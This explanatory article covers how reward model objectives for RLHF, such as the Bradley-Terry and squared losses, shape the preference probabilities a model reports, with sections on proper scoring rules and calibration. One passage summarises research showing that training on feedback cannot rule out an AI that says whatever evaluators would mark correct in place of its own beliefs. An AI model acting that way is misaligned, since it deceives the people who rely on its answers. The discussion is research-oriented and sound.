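# Which reward model training objectives yield honest preference probabilities

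## Reward models, proper scoring rules and calibration

A reward model is a machine-learning model, usually built from a language model, that scores responses to a prompt or picks the better of two. Developers train it on preference data, which records which of two responses people chose. They then use its scores to train another language model, called the policy, or to select among the policy's outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is one of the stages that turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant.

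Most reward models produce, explicitly or implicitly, a probability that a person would prefer response A to response B. Whether that probability can be taken at face value depends partly on the training objective. The theory of proper scoring rules, which has roots in weather forecasting, can be used to work out which probability is optimal to report under a given objective.

### How preference pairs train a reward model

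*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic recipe into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they generate responses with the language model, rate them with the reward model, and use a reinforcement learning algorithm to make highly rated responses more likely.

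In the second step, each training record holds a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The usual reward model is a language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a text into a single number. The model scores each response separately, and a link function converts the difference between the two scores into a predicted probability that A wins. The common choice is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), under which a difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 0.85 gives about 0.70. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices more probable, most often with the Bradley-Terry loss, the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the recorded choice.

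### The preference probability

The quantity to recover is the preference probability p. For a given prompt and pair of responses A and B, p is the probability that an annotator drawn at random from a stated population prefers A to B. If everyone in the population has a settled preference, p is the share who prefer A, so p = 0.7 when 70 out of 100 people would choose A. If people would answer differently on different days, p also averages over that variation.

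A preference probability needs a stated population because groups can split differently over the same two answers. Medical students and retired nurses, for example, may prefer one answer about headaches at different rates, so each group has its own correct preference probability. p is also easy to confuse with the probability that A is the better answer. If 70% of annotators prefer A because they miss an appealing mistake in it, p is 0.7 even though A is wrong.

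Nobody observes p directly. A typical record holds one vote, y = 1 if the annotator picked A and y = 0 if the annotator picked B. So the objective has to compare a reported probability q with a single yes-or-no outcome and still make q = p the best report. Weather forecasters have the same problem when they announce a 70% chance of rain, and then it either rains or stays dry.

### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

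A scoring rule assigns a number to each combination of report and outcome. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game. John McCarthy first stated the general condition for such a rule clearly in 1956.

Treat the score as a loss, so that lower is better. If A wins with probability p, a report of q has the expected loss

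p · loss(q, 1) + (1 − p) · loss(q, 0).

The rule is *proper* if, for every p, reporting q = p minimizes the expected loss. It is *strictly proper* if q = p is always the only report that does so.

Two strictly proper rules matter most here. The Brier score is the squared error (q − y)². The logarithmic score, or log loss, is −ln q when A wins and −ln(1 − q) when B wins. A little algebra shows why the truth is the unique optimum of each. The expected Brier loss rearranges to

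p(1 − p) + (q − p)²,

where the first term is out of the forecaster's hands and the second is zero only at q = p. For the log loss, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to q is (q − p)/(q(1 − q)). It is negative below p and positive above it, so the curve has its one minimum at p. The extra cost of any other report is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another.

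For p = 0.7, the table gives the expected result of five possible reports under the two strictly proper rules and two other popular measures, absolute error |q − y| and accuracy (how often the response with the higher reported probability wins, with half credit for a tie).

| Report q | Brier loss | Log loss | Absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.632 | 0.46 | 70% |
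| 0.7 | **0.21** | **0.611** | 0.42 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.765 | 0.34 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | **0.30** | 70% |

Both strictly proper rules reach their minimum at 0.7. Absolute error keeps falling up to a report of 1, because its expected value for a report of q is 0.7 − 0.4q. A model trained on it would therefore minimize its loss by assigning probability 1 to whichever side has the majority. Accuracy is 70% for reports of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, because it depends only on which side the report favors.

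Accuracy and absolute error fail in different ways. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, class accuracy (their "zero-one score") as proper but not strictly proper, because reporting the true probability maximizes the expected score but so do many other reports. Absolute error is not proper at all. With two outcomes it equals one minus the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster placed on what happened, and *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses the linear score as its example of an improper rule. It is easy to use the linear score by mistake in reward modelling. Lambert points out that maximizing the expected probability of the recorded choices differs from maximizing the expected log-probability. The first is the linear score and pushes reports to 0 or 1, while the second is the log score, so leaving out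 the logarithm would change what the model learns to report.

The argument so far covers one pair with a known p, but a reward model faces a different p for every pair. A result given by Waghmare and Ziegel covers this case. If a model can choose its report separately for each input, a strictly proper rule averaged over all inputs is minimized exactly when the model reports the true conditional probability for each one. One vote per pair is therefore enough in principle, provided that the votes come from random members of the population. The result holds only for inputs that the training distribution produces. For a kind of response that never appears in the data, every report is equally optimal.

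An objective *elicits* a quantity when reporting that quantity is its population optimum, meaning the best result achievable with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. An *honest objective* is one whose population optimum gives the true preference probability, either directly or through a known, invertible link such as the logistic function. "Honest" here describes the objective's incentives and doesn't imply that the model has intentions.

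### Savage's characterization

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and one description covers them all. Leonard Savage set it out in 1971, building on McCarthy, and Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous. The description is easier to follow with rewards than with losses, so we flip the signs.

Draw a convex curve G over the interval from 0 to 1, that is, a curve that never bends downwards. Reporting q amounts to choosing the straight line that touches the curve at q. The expected reward is the height of that line at the true probability p, or in symbols

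G(q) + (p − q) · G′(q).

A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no tangent is higher at p than the curve itself, and the tangent at p reaches that height. If the curve is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, no other tangent reaches it. The theorem also includes the converse. Subject to some technical conditions about infinite values, every proper rule comes from a convex curve in this way, and every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex one.

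For the Brier score, the curve is G(q) = −q(1 − q). At p = 0.7, the tangent at 0.9 has a height of −0.25 and the tangent at 0.7 has a height of −0.21. These are the two Brier losses from the table with the sign reversed. For accuracy, the curve is the larger of q and 1 − q, which forms a V. Its right arm is straight, so all reports above one half share the same tangent and get the same reward. Absolute error can't be represented by tangents to a convex curve. A forecaster who always reported the truth would expect −0.42 at p = 0.7, but the line for a report of 1 has a height of −0.30 there, and a tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve.

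All strictly proper rules have the same optimum, but the choice among them matters because a model always falls short of it. In the table, the Brier score is the same for reports of 0.5 and 0.9, since both miss by 0.2, but the log loss is clearly lower for 0.5. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such differences in ranking imperfect forecasts persist even with infinite data. Gneiting and Raftery describe where these differences come from. One can read any proper rule for a yes-or-no event as a weighted total of losses over simple decisions of the form "act if the probability exceeds t". The Brier score weights all thresholds t equally, whereas the log loss uses the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of one half and about 101 at 0.99. This gives developers a reason to prefer the log loss if they care about the difference between 0.99 and 0.999, but a reason to worry about it if they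 suspect that many of the labels are mistakes, because a single confident miss can add a very large loss.

### Calibration, and why it is weaker than honesty

A model is calibrated if a fraction q of the cases where it reports probability q turn out true. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) gives the standard example of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, of which 80 should be correct. People can check calibration across many pairs even if each pair has only one vote, although a single vote can't show whether a report of 0.7 was right for that pair.

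The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the n predictions into bins by reported probability, compare the average report with the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |average report in bin k − observed frequency in bin k|.

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero, but so do some useless models. For example, a forecaster who predicts the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated by construction. Such forecasts often lack what Gneiting and Raftery call sharpness, the concentration of the predictions. The same problem arises easily with preference data. If the developer shuffles which response counts as A, then A wins half the time, and a model that always reports 0.5 has an ECE of zero even though its predictions give no information about which response is preferred.

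The Brier score, unlike ECE, registers the difference, and a decomposition familiar to meteorologists shows how:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between reports and observed frequencies, so lower values are better despite the name. Resolution is the average squared distance between the frequency for each report and the overall frequency, and it measures how well the reports separate cases with different probabilities. Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus that frequency, so it depends only on the data.

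Suppose A is always the longer of two responses. On half the pairs 90% of annotators prefer the longer one, and on the other half they split evenly, so that A wins 70% of the time overall. Compare three reward models:

| Reports on the two kinds of pair | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
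| 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The first model is calibrated, but it assigns the wrong probability to every pair. The second assigns the right probability to every pair, so it is also calibrated. The third model's probabilities are all ten points too high, so a ranking by ECE alone would put it last, but its Brier score is better than the first model's because it distinguishes between the two kinds of pair.

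Honesty on each pair therefore implies calibration, but a model can be calibrated without being honest on every pair. Neither property guarantees that the reports are informative. If annotators split evenly on every pair, an honest model would always report 0.5 and have no resolution, because of the question annotators were asked rather than a flaw in the model.

The model in the first row may be unable to distinguish the two kinds of pair. In that case, 0.7 is the best probability it can report, and a strictly proper loss will lead it there. A report of 0.7 can therefore mean that 70% of people prefer A, or that the model is averaging over cases it cannot tell apart. The latter is a form of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge rather than real disagreement among annotators. Determining which meaning applies requires many votes on the same pair.

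### When the loss is right and the number is wrong

A strictly proper loss determines only the target, so a reward model trained with one can still report a wrong probability. One possible reason is the labels. If the dataset keeps only the majority verdict of a large panel, then y is almost always 1 when p = 0.7, and the best report on those labels is close to 1. The error here comes from using the majority verdict as the outcome variable, not from the loss.

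The other reason is the limits of the model or its training. Training minimizes the average loss over a finite set of records, which a network with enough capacity can memorize. If each pair has one vote, the lowest possible training loss comes from assigning probability 1 to every recorded winner, whatever p was. Guo and colleagues saw this pattern in the image classifiers of 2017. Once a network classified nearly all its training examples correctly, it could reduce the log loss further only by raising its confidence. On one dataset, the error on unseen images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse, so the classifier's probabilities became less reliable even as its accuracy improved. Lambert reports that developers most commonly train reward models for one pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

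Two common methods reduce this last kind of error without changing the network. Both fit a small correction by minimizing the log loss on held-out data. *Platt scaling* takes the network's raw output z, before conversion to a probability, and replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b), where a and b are fitted. *Temperature scaling* divides the raw output by a single positive number T. A T above 1 pulls all the probabilities towards one half, and a T below 1 pushes them away from it. Dividing by a positive number never changes which option comes first, so accuracy stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) also relies on this property when it uses temperature scaling as a baseline. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

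For a reward model that scores responses separately, z is the score difference, and Platt scaling and temperature scaling are nearly the same. Swapping A and B flips the sign of z, and the probabilities reported before and after the swap should add up to 1. With Platt scaling, they do only if b = 0, which reduces it to temperature scaling with T = 1/a. A nonzero b makes sense only if the order in which the responses are shown affects the votes.

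If a reward model is overconfident about poetry and underconfident about arithmetic, a single temperature T can't fully correct both. Temperature scaling also can't add resolution where the scores fail to separate the pairs. And because it calibrates the model against held-out votes, it will reproduce whatever is wrong with those labels.

### What "honest" does not cover

The guarantee behind a strictly proper scoring rule is about expected score, so it applies only to forecasters who care about nothing else, and people often care about other things. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* argues that a proper scoring rule can reliably elicit a person's beliefs only if one knows everything that drives that person's attitude to uncertainty.

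Ordinary training avoids the problem because it minimizes the average loss directly, but a developer can bring the problem back by transforming the score. Multiplying a loss by a positive constant, or adding a term that depends only on the outcome, does not change the optimal report, but squaring the Brier loss does. With p = 0.7, the best report drops to about 0.57, because squaring penalizes large misses so heavily that a report closer to 0.5 has a lower expected loss.

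A scoring rule also needs an outcome to score. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with what people usually want from an honest AI system, which is a sincere answer even when the answer earns no reward and nobody can check it. The paper distinguishes truthfulness (saying what is true) from honesty (saying what one believes to be true), and proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This is because two different policies can get full marks in training. One gives the agent's own best guess, and the other gives whatever the evaluator would mark as correct. Their answers differ only later, on questions where the evaluator is wrong.

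That result applies somewhat oddly to preference probabilities, because here the evaluator's verdict is itself the target. A reward model trained on an objective that is honest in the sense used here does best by predicting what annotators would choose, including their mistakes. For the answer with the attractive mistake, its optimal prediction is 0.7. The model may also represent the mistake internally, but a proper scoring rule applied to annotators' votes does not reward it for revealing that.

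## What the Bradley-Terry loss makes a model report

The Bradley-Terry loss is the log loss applied to a probability that the model computes from the difference between two scores. If the labels are random votes from the population, a reward model therefore minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true preference probabilities, provided that some set of scores can express them. Some preferences do not fit any set of scores. A finite dataset must also contain enough information to determine the scores, which is hard to achieve with one vote per pair.

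### The loss and its optimum

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the underlying model in 1952. Each item has a positive strength, and item A beats item B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). An item of strength 7 therefore beats one of strength 3 in 70% of comparisons. To get from strengths to reward models, Lambert writes each strength as s = e^r, where the score r can be any real number, and divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A):

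P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))) = σ(r_A − r_B).

The loss for one record is then −ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). Some code uses the equivalent expression ln(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)).

Now take one pair with preference probability p and write d for the score difference r_A − r_B. The expected loss is

−p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)),

which is the expected log loss of the report q = σ(d). Its derivative with respect to d is simply σ(d) − p. As with any strictly proper loss, the only minimum is at the true probability, σ(d) = p, which gives

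d = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This quantity is the log-odds of A winning. For p = 0.7 it is ln(7/3), or 0.847.

| Preference probability p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal score difference | 0 | 0.405 | 0.847 | 2.197 | 4.595 | 6.907 | infinite |

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, extend this to a whole dataset without assuming that people have internal scores. They show that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus an average of the Kullback-Leibler divergences between the true and reported preference probabilities for each pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. Each divergence is zero when the reported probability is correct, so if any set of scores can reproduce all the true probabilities, minimizing the loss finds one. If none can,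 minimizing the loss finds the scores with the smallest average divergence, which depend on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

### Why a single score is not a probability

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. If one model scores a pair of responses 3 and 2.153 and another scores them −5 and −5.847, both give a preference probability of 0.7. But putting the first response's score alone through the logistic function gives 0.95 for one model and 0.007 for the other. The labels do fix the scale of the scores, because doubling them all would change the reported probability from 0.7 to 0.845 and raise the expected loss.

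If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores doesn't change the loss, and the constant can differ for each prompt. A score of 3 for an answer about cooking and a score of 1 for an answer about taxes therefore don't show which answer is better. The constant the network produces for each prompt depends on its initial weights and on how it generalizes across prompts, and the labels don't constrain it directly. Comparisons between responses to different prompts would constrain the differences between these constants. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) found no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt, although developers usually do.

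A single reward has no intrinsic meaning as a probability, because adding the same constant to every reward leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. Descriptions of reward models often blur this point. Lambert loosely describes their output as the probability that a text is "of high quality", a few paragraphs before deriving this invariance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes from the invariance that a single reward is not meaningful as a probability, and recommends an extra calibration layer for uses such as blocking unsafe responses. That layer needs its own labels, because the probability that a response is safe or correct differs from the probability that people prefer it to another response. A developer who only wants a preference probability can choose a reference response and compute σ(r_A − r_reference), the probability that A beats the reference.

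Bradley-Terry training can also distort the probabilities of a model that starts with good ones, even when it preserves the model's ranking. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tests this on language models that predict the outcomes of actions. Bradley-Terry training raised a measure of misplaced probability, called phantom mass, from 0.8 to about 40 percentage points. Two other objectives and a control run, starting from the same model, kept it at or below 1.4 points. The Bradley-Terry model still ranked situations correctly by risk, and decisions based on its output were nearly as good as before after the researchers re-tuned the decision threshold. But re-tuning required true outcomes, which the comparisons were supposed to replace.

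### Preferences that scores cannot express

A model that gives each response one score has fewer degrees of freedom than there are pairs of responses, so some pairs' log-odds are determined by others'. For example, the log-odds that A beats C must equal the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C. Xing (2026) states in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that scores that reproduce the preference probabilities exist if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

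The clearest violation is a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time, the log-odds around the loop add up to 3 × 0.847 = 2.54. Score differences around a loop must add up to zero, so no scores fit. A cycle can occur even when every individual is consistent. If a third of the population ranks the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A.

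The best compromise is the set of scores at which the derivative of the expected loss with respect to each score is zero. If the data contain all three pairs equally often, each response's predicted win rates must have the same sum as its actual win rates. In the cycle, A wins 70% of its comparisons with B and 30% of its comparisons with C, for a total of 1.0. B and C have the same total. Equal scores predict 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 for each response. Because the loss is convex in the scores, equal scores minimize it, so the model reports 0.5 for every pair.

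Those reported probabilities are perfectly calibrated if the data include each pair in both orders, but every one is wrong by 20 percentage points.

Preferences can also violate the condition without forming a cycle. The table shows two such cases alongside the cycle, with the true probability first and the best Bradley-Terry fit second. In all three, each pair appears equally often in the data.

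| Pattern | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 70% → 50% | 70% → 50% | 30% → 50% |
| Equal majorities | 70% → 64% | 70% → 64% | 70% → 76% |
| Reversal | 60% → 47% | 88% → 75% | 60% → 73% |

In the second row, the majority ranks A first, B second and C third, and the true probability is 70% for each pair. Scores that gave 70% for both A over B and B over C would imply about 84% for A over C, so the fitted probabilities are below 70% for the first two pairs and above 70% for the third. If the developer had collected no comparisons of A with C, the model would have fitted the other two pairs exactly and reported 84% for A over C.

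The third row gives numbers for one case of an example from Xing. A majority prefers A to each of the other responses, but the fitted model ranks B first. When all pairs are equally frequent, the Bradley-Terry ranking follows total wins. B totals 1.28 because it beats C by a wide margin, while A totals 1.20 from two narrow wins. Xing attributes such patterns to annotators noticing some differences between responses more easily than others. The model can therefore get the order of the responses wrong, as well as the size of the probabilities.

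More data doesn't fix any of these patterns. Pukdee and colleagues showed this using synthetic preferences over 16 items. They built one set of preferences that scores could express and another that no scores could, and both sets had the same best-fitting scores. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the best-fitting ones for both sets. The average error in the reported probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that scores could express, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other.

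Measuring how often real preferences violate the condition is harder, because it requires many votes on pairs that form loops. Xing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. After Xing removed ties and pairs with few comparisons, 15,001 votes remained on 74 pairs drawn from 32 language models. The part of the log-odds that no scores could represent made up 4.2% of their total squared size, whereas sampling noise alone would have produced 2.5% on average. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, a share at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

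The misfit was small, though. The best scores lost 0.0034 bits per comparison, and Xing estimates that only about 0.0013 bits remained after allowing for noise. The 70% cycle loses 0.119 bits, about 90 times that estimate. The evidence also weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The test compared whole language models, pooling votes over many prompts, so large violations among individual responses to one prompt could have averaged out.

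An ordinary preference dataset couldn't reveal such violations. According to Sun and colleagues, a typical response appears in only one comparison, so the comparisons form isolated pairs with no loops. Whatever the probabilities on those pairs, some set of scores will fit them, so the restriction only matters when the model predicts the outcome of comparisons that nobody made.

According to Pukdee and colleagues, scores are sure to be adequate if the chosen and rejected responses to a given prompt are statistically independent, as they would be if a developer drew winners from one generator and losers from another. The best score for a response is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. They warn that the Bradley-Terry model may fit poorly when someone makes the winner by editing the loser, because the two are then closely related.

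### Models that read both responses together

A model can avoid the restriction by taking the prompt and both responses as input together and computing one number, f(A, B). The logistic function of f(A, B) is the model's probability that A wins. The log loss on that probability has the same optimum as before, f(A, B) = ln(p/(1 − p)), but the values of f around a cycle don't have to sum to zero. The model can therefore report 0.7 for all three winners in the 70% cycle.

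This flexibility has drawbacks. A Bradley-Terry model's probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A always add up to 1, whereas a joint model may favour whichever response comes first. Developers can remove that inconsistency by using half of f(A, B) − f(B, A) as the log-odds. Comparing every pair among 16 responses takes 120 evaluations even if each pair is evaluated in only one order, while a model that scores each response separately needs 16. A joint model also doesn't give a reinforcement learning algorithm a single reward to maximize. Xing mentions that some researchers working on such general preference models instead look for an equilibrium of a game in which policies compete for annotators' votes.

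Pukdee and colleagues analyse another objective that doesn't use scores. Their generative objective trains a model to estimate the probability that a given prompt appears with a given winner and loser. The probability that A is preferred to B is then the probability of the record in which A wins, divided by the combined probability of that record and the one in which B wins. This objective also recovers the true preference probabilities if the model can fit the distribution of records. But the model must learn how often each prompt and pair of responses occurs, which the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require.

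### What one vote per pair does to the scores

The optimum at 0.847 assumes unlimited votes. With a single vote for A, the recorded share is 100%, and the best-fitting score difference is infinite. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score difference d is −(1 − σ(d)), which moves toward zero as d grows but never reaches it, so training always pushes towards a larger difference. The derivative is about −0.27 at d = 1, −0.007 at d = 5 and −0.00005 at d = 10.

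In a network, the pairs share parameters, so the model can't set each score difference freely. But once it ranks every training pair the way the annotators did, multiplying all its scores by 1.1 lowers the training loss, and doing so again lowers it further. Statisticians call such data separable, and no finite scores minimise the training loss on it. The larger scale also makes the model more confident on new pairs, without changing which response it favours.

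Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues described this problem in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024, first released in 2023). When everyone prefers the same response in a pair, the true preference probability is 1, which requires an infinite score difference. They pointed out that a small sample can look unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent votes will all go to A about half the time.

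They were mainly concerned with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They argued that standard RLHF is more robust because its reward models underfit, since developers regularize them and the scores never get near infinity. This helps the policy but complicates honesty, because the confidence such a model reports on its training pairs depends partly on the regularization and on when training stopped. The probabilities stay too close to 0.5 if training stops too early and become extreme if it stops too late, and the training loss doesn't show when they are right.

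*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how much one rare comparison can distort the fitted scores. In its example, three options have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first and second options 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. The first option wins that single comparison with probability σ(1) = 0.73, which makes the fitted difference between the two plus infinity. It loses with probability 0.27, which makes the difference minus infinity. In that case, a policy trained on the scores would choose the third option over the best one, despite the 1,000 comparisons of the other pair.

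They also ran a test with neural networks to help separate the possible causes. They took prompts and responses from a dataset of human preferences, but generated new labels at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities of a 6-billion-parameter reward model. The labels were therefore unbiased draws from known probabilities computed from scores. Reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters still began to overfit, with their loss on held-out comparisons rising after one or two passes over the data. Neither the loss function nor biased labels can explain this overfitting, which suggests that it comes from training on a limited sample.

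To reduce this overfitting, Zhu and colleagues start with hard labels and, after each pass, move every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. On pairs with many comparisons, the model's scores change faster than the labels, so the reported probability approaches the observed share of votes. On rare pairs, the labels move towards 0.5 before the model has learned much from them. In their experiments, the held-out loss kept falling where ordinary training overfitted. But these benefits depend on when training stops. In the equations they use to describe the method, the only equilibrium is a score difference of 0 for every pair, so a model trained for long enough would report 0.5 everywhere.

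Single votes are still useful because a network can learn from similar pairs. One vote on each of a thousand similar pairs can identify a probability almost as well as a thousand votes on one pair, as long as the network can't treat each pair as a special case. Sun and colleagues prove a version of this. If the true score is a sufficiently smooth function of a response's numerical representation, and a network of suitable size gets close to the lowest training loss it can reach, the error in its preference probabilities shrinks towards zero as the data grow. The result depends on the limits on smoothness and network size, which prevent the network from memorizing votes.

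Their result also shows why scores are less reliable when preferences are lopsided. A small error in the preference probability p produces an error in the score difference equal to roughly the probability error divided by p(1 − p). An error of one-tenth of a percentage point therefore shifts the difference by 0.004 at p = 0.5 and by about 0.1 at p = 0.99. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses of fairly similar quality. They also argue that a correct ranking is enough for choosing among outputs, in which case errors of scale matter less.

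Other work has examined how the network and its optimizer contribute to extreme or uneven scores:

- Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace poor performance on unfamiliar inputs to excessive variation in the length of the network's internal state vectors. The final linear layer multiplies that vector by fixed weights, so a longer vector can produce a more extreme score. They add a penalty that pushes the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. For a prompt with only two responses, this need not conflict with honesty, because scores of d/2 and −d/2 sum to zero and keep the difference d.
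- *When Distance Distracts* shows that the size of a Bradley-Terry update depends on the prediction error and also on how far apart the two responses are in the network's final representation. Two responses with similar representations produce a weak update even if the model has misjudged them badly. This doesn't move the optimum, but it can affect which pairs the model has learned by the time training ends.
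- *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) examines classifiers rather than reward models. Training with Muon, a recent optimizer, produced unusually large margins on the training data and a training ECE near zero, together with severe overconfidence on test data. A low calibration error on the pairs used for training is therefore no evidence of calibration on new ones.

### When a low loss guarantees calibration

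A trained reward model never reaches the population optimum exactly, and a model that falls short can be miscalibrated even when it is trained with a proper loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through the logistic function. The example has one input x, and the true probability of a positive label is 0 for x below −1, 0.5 for x between −1 and 1, and 1 for x above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so between −1 and 1 it reports a range of probabilities where the truth is always 0.5. A model that reported 0.5 for every x would be perfectly calibrated, but it would have a higher log loss.

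A model is perfectly calibrated when each probability it reports matches the observed frequency. Their theorem shows that this holds exactly when no function applied to the predictions alone, without looking at the inputs again, lowers the expected value of a strictly proper loss. For example, if A wins only 70% of the cases where the model reports 0.8, changing each 0.8 to 0.7 lowers the loss.

The theorem makes this approximate, and it restricts post-processing to simple, smooth functions. For the log loss, the function acts on the log-odds t that the model computes before the final logistic step. It may replace t with t + η(t), where the adjustment η is never larger than 4 and never changes faster than t itself. Let G be the largest reduction in expected log loss that any such function achieves. Let s be the smooth calibration error, which is the largest average value of

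(outcome − reported probability) × weight

over all weights that lie between −1 and 1 and vary gradually with t. It plays the same role as ECE but avoids sharp bins. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

2s² ≤ G ≤ 4s.

For example, if no permitted adjustment can lower the log loss by more than 0.005, then s is at most 0.05. Conversely, the upper bound means that post-processing can lower the log loss of a nearly calibrated model only slightly.

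In a reward model, t is the score difference d, so the theorem applies to the reported preference probabilities. In the cycle example, every difference is 0, and no function of the difference can improve the loss when each pair is counted in both orders. The model therefore passes the test, which is the right result because it is calibrated even though it is wrong about every pair. In the example with equal majorities, the model fails the test. Its differences are 0.58 and 1.15, and a permitted adjustment can move both to 0.847, which would correct all three probabilities and lower the average log loss by about 0.008.

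Błasiok and colleagues use the theorem to suggest why modern neural networks are often well calibrated. A deep network could make a simple adjustment to its predictions with a few extra layers, so good training should not leave such an easy improvement available. This argument is weaker for a Bradley-Terry model than for an ordinary classifier, because extra layers in a reward model act on each response's score before the subtraction, while the adjustment has to act on the difference. In the equal-majorities example, no amount of depth would help, because no three scores have all three differences equal to 0.847. A model that reads both responses together doesn't have this limitation, so the original argument applies to it.

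The theorem also concerns the expected loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the recorded votes. Błasiok and colleagues consider the two losses close enough to treat as equal when a model sees each example only once, as in much language model training. This is another reason to train a reward model with only one pass over the comparisons.

A developer can estimate G by fitting a smooth curve from score differences to log-odds on held-out comparisons and measuring how much the log loss falls. A large drop means the reported probabilities need correcting. If the best curve is a straight line through zero, temperature scaling is enough. A curved correction can fix the pairwise probabilities too, but in general no new set of individual scores will reproduce the corrected probabilities.

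## Other pairwise losses and the probabilities they imply

Developers often replace the Bradley-Terry loss with another function of the same score difference, usually to limit overfitting or to account for how strongly annotators felt. This tends to change the optimal score difference, so applying the logistic function to it gives the wrong probability. For most of these losses, a different function recovers the preference probability p, but for a few, no function does.

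### Each loss has its own link

Call the winner's score minus the loser's score the margin m, and let f(m) be the loss on one record. With d = r_A − r_B as before, a vote for A costs f(d) and a vote for B costs f(−d). The expected loss is

p · f(d) + (1 − p) · f(−d).

Where f is differentiable, the derivative with respect to d must be zero at the minimum. That gives p · f′(d) = (1 − p) · f′(−d), and solving for p gives

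p = f′(−d) / (f′(d) + f′(−d)).

The right-hand side is the loss's link function. If it strictly increases with d, every score difference corresponds to exactly one p, and the objective is honest. A strictly convex loss that always decreases as the margin grows meets this condition, because raising d makes f steeper at −d and flatter at d. For the Bradley-Terry loss, f′(m) = −σ(−m) and the denominator is −1, so the formula gives p = σ(d).

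Statisticians call losses that pass *proper composite*. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Bipartite Ranking via Strongly Proper Losses* (2012) defines a proper composite loss as a proper loss on probabilities combined with a strictly increasing link. The squared, squared hinge, logistic and exponential losses all have this form. In *Composite Binary Losses*, Reid and Williamson (2009) worked out in general when a loss on a margin does.

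The table applies the formula to seven losses. The fourth and fifth columns show the probabilities a developer would get by applying the ordinary logistic function to the optimal score difference.

| Loss | f(m), with q = σ(m) | Optimal d at p = 0.7 | σ(d) at p = 0.7 | σ(d) at p = 0.9 | Function that recovers p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | −ln q | 0.847 | 0.70 | 0.90 | σ(d) |
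| Squared | (1 − m)² | 0.400 | 0.60 | 0.69 | (1 + d)/2 |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | 0.424 | 0.60 | 0.75 | σ(2d) |
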